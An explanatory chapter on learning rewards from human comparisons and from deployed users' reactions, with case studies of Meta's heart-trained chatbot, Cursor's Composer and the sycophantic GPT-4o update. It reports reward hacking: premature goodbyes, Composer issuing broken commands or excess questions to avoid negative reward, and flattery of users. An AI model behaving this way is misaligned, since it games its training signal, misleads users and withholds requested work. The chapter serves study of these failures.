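Because the agent maximises the reward model's predictions, even rare mistakes in them can spoil the training. Suppose people would give 990 of 1,000 possible answers a score of 1 and the other ten a score of −1. A reward model scores the 990 correctly but gives the other ten a 3. Its average error is only 0.04, but an agent that learns to produce the highest-scoring answers will produce only those ten.

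### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two short clips of a robot, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each option a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The predicted chance that they prefer the higher-scoring option is 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

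Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice shifts the gap towards the chosen option, in proportion to the probability the model had given the other option. If the gap is 1 in favour of A, a choice of A raises it by 0.27 units and a choice of B lowers it by 0.73. When 73 people in 100 choose A, these changes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the gap stays at 1.

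The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Engineers therefore have to choose a zero point. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the average score of answers written by people to 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

People also sometimes press the wrong key. When two scores differ by 10, the formula gives the worse option almost no chance of being chosen, so a single mistake would have a large effect on the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices were random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

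### Training the policy with a KL penalty

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can now train the policy on the scores. For language models, engineers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained policy away from its starting policy. The reward for giving answer y to prompt x becomes

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

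Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and A scores 1 more than B. Making A more likely pays as long as A's score minus its penalty is higher than B's. It stops paying when the two are equal, which happens when

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β = 0.5, the last factor is e², or about 7.4. This raises the odds of A from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, and its probability from 10% to 45%. A and B then have the same total, 0.25. For A, this is a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.75, and for B, it is a reward of 0 plus a bonus of 0.25 for having become less likely.

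A weight of 2 would raise the probability of A only to about 15%, and a weight of 0.1 to above 99.9%. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give A.

The penalty holds back good and bad changes alike, because it doesn't depend on whether a high score is deserved. It is useful because the reward model is more likely to be accurate on answers similar to those people have judged, and most of the judged answers come from policies close to the starting one. But if training continues long enough against the same reward model, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising.

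### Collecting new judgements

As the policy improves, it does things that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of training in which people gave all their comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

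The full procedure is therefore a loop:

1. People compare samples of the current policy's behaviour.
2. Engineers fit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's scores, usually with a KL penalty if the policy is a language model.
4. People compare samples of the new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues ran all these steps at the same time and asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

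### Doing without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy can also be used to calculate the score gap from the change in an answer's odds. If training with β = 0.5 has multiplied the odds by 7.4, the gap must have been 0.5 × log 7.4 = 1. Direct preference optimisation, a method by Rafailov and colleagues, puts this implied gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the policy's probabilities in a similar formula and extends it from single choices to whole runs. Such methods avoid training a second network, and are the better choice when a team has a fixed set of comparisons that already covers the behaviour it wants. A separate reward model is more useful when the agent has to try many new things between rounds of human judgement, because the model can score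 attempts that nobody has compared.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips lasting one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a similar agent trained on the game's score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no written reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

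Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers themselves were the judges for the backflip and two of the robot tasks. Still, human judgement had become affordable. Five hours of comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

OpenAI applied the method to a much wider range of tasks with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the company used to train GPT-3 by imitation. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

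Part of that gain came from the example answers. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on examples 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the reward added. InstructGPT also avoided positive circuits, because each episode ended after one answer.

### What each kind of judgement tells the learner

| Judgement | What the learner finds out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
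| Comparison | Which of two options is better, but not by how much or whether either is good | The person has to watch or read two options for one yes-or-no answer |
| Ranking | The order of several options | Nine answers give 36 pairs for nine readings instead of 72, but the person has to keep all nine in mind |
| Rating | Roughly how good one option is | The person sees only one option, but people use scales differently |
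| Correction | How the behaviour should change | The person has to know what would be better, and pushing a robot arm into place may need special equipment |

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than predicting exact reward totals, which varied widely in size. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

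*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes R4, a newer method that uses ratings but ignores the distances between them. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted returns, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the mean squared difference between these ranks and the person's ratings. Suppose a person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, for bad, neutral and good, and the model predicts returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the error is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. The error falls to zero when the predicted returns put the clips in the right order, however far apart those returns are.

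Eight people tested R4 on two simulated robot tasks, giving 100 ratings for each task they did. They chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class. Despite these differences, agents trained with R4 learned faster and earned higher returns than agents trained with an earlier rating method on the same ratings. Participants rated the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

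The study didn't ask anyone to make comparisons, so it can't show that ratings work better than comparisons for real people. Kharyal and colleagues did test R4 against three comparison methods using simulated feedback. R4 reached significantly higher final returns than all three in four of six tasks, even though each comparison covered two clips and each rating only one. But the simulated raters scored clips by the true reward and always gave the same clip the same rating.

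### Correcting a reward that someone has already written

A model can learn from fewer human judgements if it only has to correct a rough reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a reward that a person or a language model has written in advance. Suppose the written reward favours clip A over clip B by 1, but people choose B 73% of the time. To match that 73%, the total reward has to favour B by 1, so the correction has to favour B by 2. Where the written reward already agrees with people, the correction can stay close to 0.

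In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a window. The written reward was only for moving the gripper closer to the window. Five volunteers compared clips, with a limit of 400 comparisons. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. However, the volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a guide, so their choices may have been more accurate than those of people who see only the clips.

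The hand-written reward also helps when some labels are wrong. In a simulated button-pressing task with 10% of labels wrong, a method using only comparisons succeeded 16% of the time, while the version that corrected a simple hand-written reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%. On a physical robot arm that had to pick up a block and move it, Cao and colleagues reached 85% success after 600,000 steps of training in simulation, when PEBBLE was still at 0%. A formula supplied all the labels in these two tests, so they show how much feedback the method needs but not how well it handles human judgements.

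### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Using the Bradley–Terry formula with summed rewards means assuming that people also judge clips by their summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose the corridor robot starts five steps from the door and gets −1 for each step, without discounting. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split, but nearly everyone would prefer the first clip.

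Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the best return possible from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best return possible after taking action a there. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, the best return possible from the robot's starting point was −5. The robot received a reward of −2 during the clip and ended seven steps from the door, so the best total it can now get is −9, and the regret is 4. If the formula uses regret instead of summed reward, it predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

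Regret is an advantage with the sign reversed, measured against the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. Using regret is therefore similar to COACH's method, which treats praise and criticism as an advantage.

Choosing the wrong account can make an agent learn the wrong goal. If people compare summed rewards, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their choices between clips of equal length. But adding 2 to the corridor robot's reward turns −1 per step into +1, and the robot then does best by never reaching the door. Choices based on regret can differ between these two rewards. Knox and colleagues ran into the problem with summed rewards in their experiments and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

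Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning above the safe option, and the safe option above losing. Her ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be a bad choice. Someone who judges the decision rather than the outcome would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

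Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from Mechanical Turk workers in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward and led to policies that did the task better. But the task was a small grid with no randomness, where people can easily see the best route. Using regret means assuming that the judge recognises good decisions, which is less likely when she isn't an expert. *SP3O* (2026) similarly objects that the regret account assumes people know how the environment works, and proposes a compromise that requires them to know less.

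Designers can also change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught one group of ten people to compare summed rewards and another ten to compare regret. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards what they had learned. When other participants had the same training but judged a new task, only the training in summed reward had an effect. The researchers suspect that working out regret in an unfamiliar task was too tiring. Rewording the question on the screen also helped, but only in some settings.

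This dispute matters more for an agent that takes many steps than for a chatbot that people judge one answer at a time. A clip of the agent can end before the consequences of a decision appear, whereas a clip of the chatbot contains a single decision.

### One score for people who disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They could have been unanimous on 45% of the pairs of answers and evenly split on the rest, or about 84% of them could have preferred the same answer in each pair. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether they disagreed because the answers were equally good or because they wanted different things.

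A single reward model can't distinguish disagreement between users from uncertainty within each user. Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The Bradley–Terry fit gives short answers a reward 0.41 higher than long ones, the same gap as if every user preferred short answers 60% of the time. If the starting policy gives both kinds equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, training makes 98% of answers short. With a weight of 1, 60% of answers are short, matching the split among users, but the policy still doesn't direct the short answers to the users who want them.

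Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model depended on whose judgements it was trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on, so it had not simply memorised individual tastes. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

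Labellers' judgements may not reflect what they themselves want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes one remedy. Its reward model learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons, and a separate set of weights on those features for each person. Suppose the features are brevity and detail, a short answer scores 1 and 0 on them, and a long answer scores 0 and 1. For someone with weights of 2 and 1, the short answer leads by 1, so the model predicts that she will choose it 73% of the time. For someone with weights of 1 and 3, the long answer leads by 2, so the model predicts that she will choose it 88% of the time. A new user needs to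 make only a few comparisons, because the model has already learned the features and needs only her weights. But most people who use a chatbot will never compare answers for this purpose, so a company has to rely on the reactions they give anyway, such as an emoji or a thumbs-up.

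## Rewarding a deployed system with its users' reactions

A user signal is a user's reaction that a company takes as evidence of satisfaction with its deployed system, such as a thumbs-up or a programmer keeping a suggested line of code. The people who trained TAMER agents pressed keys to teach them, but users react for their own reasons, such as to say thank you, end a conversation or get on with their work. A company therefore has to work out what a reaction means before using it as a reward.

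The company then has to turn the signal into a reward, weigh it against other rewards, release the trained system to a test group and look for side effects. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described doing this. All three accounts come from the companies themselves, and only they hold the data behind the figures.

### Choosing a signal

Recommender systems, which choose articles, videos or products to show people, had this problem before chatbots did. A click, the most obvious signal, shows only that the headline attracted the user. As Microsoft Research (2023) points out, training a recommender to get more clicks promotes clickbait. Designers therefore combine several signals, such as likes and replies, using weights they set by hand.

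One set of weights may not suit everyone, because people use the same signal differently. Older adults click on clickbait more often than other people, so a recommender trained on clicks will show them more of it. Researchers at Microsoft instead learned a separate reward function for each kind of user. In a test on Windows Spotlight, which recommends images, the learned rewards worked better than a hand-built one.

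In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal from users of Meta's AI chatbot that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They chose the love reaction, a heart emoji that users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, but Meta has so many users that the total is still large.

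To check whether reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much each person had used it that first day. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying (for example, about 42% of users staying instead of 40%). The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

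The comparison shows that users who send hearts tend to stay, but it is only weak evidence that a chatbot trained to collect hearts will keep more of its users. An increase of 10 percentage points is 100 times the average rate of hearts, and it is associated with only a small change in retention. People who like the chatbot from the start may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

### Turning hearts into a reward

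A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, so Meta had no comparisons to train a reward model on, only separate messages, each with or without a heart. In such data, hearts given for the answer are hard to distinguish from hearts given for the subject or for something the chatbot wrote earlier.

Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public set of comparisons. They kept one random answer from each pair and labelled it as a winner or a loser. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But the people who made those comparisons were asked to judge the answers, whereas a user's heart reaction may have little to do with the answer's quality.

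Hearts are also rare. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 100,000 messages had hearts. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability that a message would get a heart. Including so many messages with hearts makes the predicted probabilities too high, but it doesn't necessarily change which of two answers gets the higher score.

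In 85% of pairs of new messages, one with a heart and one without, the reward model gave the message with a heart the higher score. The researchers also checked whether the model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They used it to score ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in the live rate of hearts. The correlation was 0.95.

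With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 0.99. A bigger limitation is that Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to get hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style. It gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns down their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the low scores for refusals.

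### Weighing hearts against helpfulness and safety

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, the weights were 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from the judgements of paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own prompts, so the safety reward applied to harmful requests and the heart reward to ordinary conversations. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Training also included a KL penalty.

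Meta then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
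| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. But the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more meaningful than the percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. These are rough conversions of average scores, but they suggest a smaller loss than "16%" does.

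The average predicted probability of a heart rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, compared with 9.7% and 28% in the live test. The reward model ranked the two versions correctly but somewhat overestimated both increases, as one would expect after the chatbot had trained on the reward model's scores.

### How certain is a 9.7% gain?

At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts. A gain of 9.7% means that the moderate version received about 1,097. Counts of rare events vary by chance, with a standard deviation close to the square root of the count. For the difference between the two counts, the standard deviation is

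√(1,000 + 1,097) ≈ 46

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the moderate version gained 97 ± 90 hearts. The true gain could plausibly be from less than 1% to almost 19%. The same calculation for the aggressive version gives 280 ± 94 hearts, or 19% to 37%.

This calculation, which Han and colleagues also use, treats every message as independent. But Meta randomised users, and some users may send hearts repeatedly. If this made the variance 50% larger, the moderate version's gain would be 97 ± 110 hearts, an interval that includes zero. The aggressive version's gain would still be clearly above zero. A team that wants to measure a gain of around 10% on a signal this rare needs many more messages, because quadrupling the number only halves the width of the interval.

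### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the chatbot began to end conversations before the user had finished. In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

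Users often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues describe the repeated goodbyes as reward hacking. They saw the repetition only in the aggressive version, although the moderate one also used "bye" more often.

The word "bye" itself probably explains little of the gain. If messages containing it were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra 2.1% of replies with the word would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone may account for much of the rest.

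Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate without any extra hearts. Suppose users give one heart in total across 100 conversations of ten messages each, which is a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight messages and still gets one heart in total, the rate rises to 0.125%, a gain of 25%. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

For now, the researchers recommend trying several weights and choosing one that doesn't cause visible hacking. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards. A goodbye would then earn its reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

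### A second team at Meta decides against it

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how another team at Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. The team concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards because an agent could exploit them too easily.

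The team found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the model undervalued questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, which led the model to favour flattery. The share of positive reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the activity alone, regardless of the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

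The team therefore used paid annotators' preferences as its main reward. It ranked candidate answers to choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, and used predicted thumbs-up and replies only as extra scores in that ranking. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But the team's measure of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues cite this failure as another reason not to train directly on user signals. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

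The team had stopped the chatbot from training directly on individual reactions, but still judged versions by user behaviour, using A/B tests that measured how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

### Cursor: rewarding code that programmers keep

Keeping code is better evidence of quality than a heart, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the consequences. Cursor first used this kind of signal to train Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor far more reactions than it could buy from raters.

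Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

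0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above 0 only when p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward on average by making no suggestion when p is lower. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 and −0.4. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, the same kind of update as REINFORCE, which needs examples of the current policy's behaviour. After each update, the company therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer.

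Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. They therefore train on real sessions:

1. Composer works with users, and the company collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
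2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of coding tests. If it shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users or any margins of error, so it is unclear how much of the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

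### Two ways Composer avoided a bad reward

Composer has to send commands in a fixed format to use tools, for example to open a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying the task earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while issuing a broken command earns no reward. Composer does better by issuing a broken command whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken commands in the data as negative examples.

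The second exploit was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the questions kept increasing and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the system and changed the reward, although Jackson and colleagues don't say exactly how.

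In both cases, Composer had learned to get a reward of 0 instead of an expected negative reward. Tab's reward deliberately allows this, because making no suggestion is right when a suggestion is likely to be wrong. Composer's users had asked it to do something, so doing nothing should have earned a lower reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in training on live users but is also more likely to be caught, because people who are trying to finish their work will object. They say each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. This is plausible when users can see the failure, as with a broken command. But users who keep an edit may not notice a security flaw in it for months, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so the reward arrives long before the flaw is found.

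Live training also hasn't replaced simulation. In May 2026, Cursor said it had trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program, and the reward came from the program's tests. Training on synthetic tasks led to reward hacking as well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot is sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them in ways that are dishonest or against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

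OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose someone shares a weak business plan. The primary reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward based on users' feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for the feedback reward, the candid answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.56. If only the weights change, to 0.6 and 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.58 and the flattering one 0.62, so training now favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

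A separate Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, tested 11 language models on personal dilemmas and found that they sided with the user 49% more often than people did. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. A reward based on what users like would therefore favour such answers, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

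But user feedback may not have been the main cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally. Without a test that removes one change at a time, nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

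Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and no automated test measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A test needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on what pleases users, such as whether the model tells them when they are wrong.

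The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say how it would measure this. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single answer. A person may read hundreds of replies before deciding whether to keep using a chatbot, and that decision doesn't show which replies were good. Someone may also keep using it because they have become dependent on it.

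In its second account, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, could now stop a release even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its testers' impressions and let some users try new models early.

OpenAI later retired GPT-4o and said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) also cites outside evidence of improvement. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. None of these results shows whether changes in how OpenAI used thumbs-up data caused the improvement.

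Sycophancy is still a problem. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 that its free users get, partly to reduce excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people on the platform. Other companies have the same problem, and it can be much worse on some subjects. In a study quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations with its model Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both subjects as exceptions. An average over all conversations can hide such high rates on particular subjects.

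### Why the three cases turned out differently

| | Meta's chatbot | Cursor's Composer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal measured | Whether a reply pleased someone enough to send a heart, often as they left | Whether users kept the edits and whether they complained | Whether users liked or disliked a reply |
| How soon it arrived | During the conversation, for about one message in 1,000 | Usually within an hour | During the conversation, if the user chose to react |
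| What checked it | Rewards for helpfulness and safety, an A/B test and staff who read the replies | Coding tests before each release, and monitoring of how often the agent made edits | A primary reward that the update weakened, automated tests, an A/B test and expert testers |
| What went wrong | Goodbyes in the middle of conversations | Broken commands and too many questions | Sycophancy |

Users give hearts and thumbs before they have had time to find out whether the advice was any good. A programmer who has run the code has more to judge by than someone who has just read an encouraging reply. The speed of the signal doesn't explain the difference, because hearts and thumbs arrive sooner than Composer's feedback.

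Meta and Cursor also discovered how their systems were exploiting the reward by checking behaviour as well as reward. Meta's staff read the replies and counted goodbyes, and Cursor tracked how often Composer made edits. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong too, but the company trusted its metrics more.

A company that can replace its model every five hours can correct a mistake quickly, and it always trains on recent behaviour. But it has to rely mostly on automated tests, because five hours is too short for testers to notice a gradual change in personality.

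### Other deployments in 2026

Online shops have an advantage over chatbots because they can check clicks against purchases. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Part of its training uses clicks as a reward and updates the model every day. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates increased the click-through rate. In a separate 30-day test, the whole system increased orders by 10.3% and seven-day retention by 3.7%. This is some evidence that the system wasn't just producing clickbait, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the click reward.

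*AgentX* (2026) uses user signals to reward an agent that rewrites the code of a recommender system. The reward comes from a live A/B test of each change. The system then keeps the change, reverses it or records it as a mistake to avoid. A change that otherwise did well can be rejected if it worsens certain protected measures. The reward combines the reactions of many users, so one person's mood matters less, but each test gives only one result.

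Users' messages may be more informative than their clicks. A follow-up message can show what was wrong with a reply, which a thumbs-down can't, and many people who would never press a feedback button will write one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes two ways to learn from ordinary conversations. One uses a person's follow-up message, such as a request for a shorter answer, to rewrite the reply they didn't like. The other trains a reward model that takes the person's earlier conversations into account.

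### Users or paid raters?

The best argument for user signals is that they come from the people the system is for. Paid raters, such as InstructGPT's contractors, have to use the company's rules to guess what a stranger wanted, while a user knows what she was trying to do and often whether it worked.

User signals also stay current as the system changes. In an A/B test by Nie and colleagues, a model trained on prompts from recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on older prompts. Its reward came from a reward model, so the result shows the value of recent conversations, not of user reactions themselves. But a company with millions of users gets both recent conversations and user reactions at almost no extra cost, while raters have to judge every new batch of answers.

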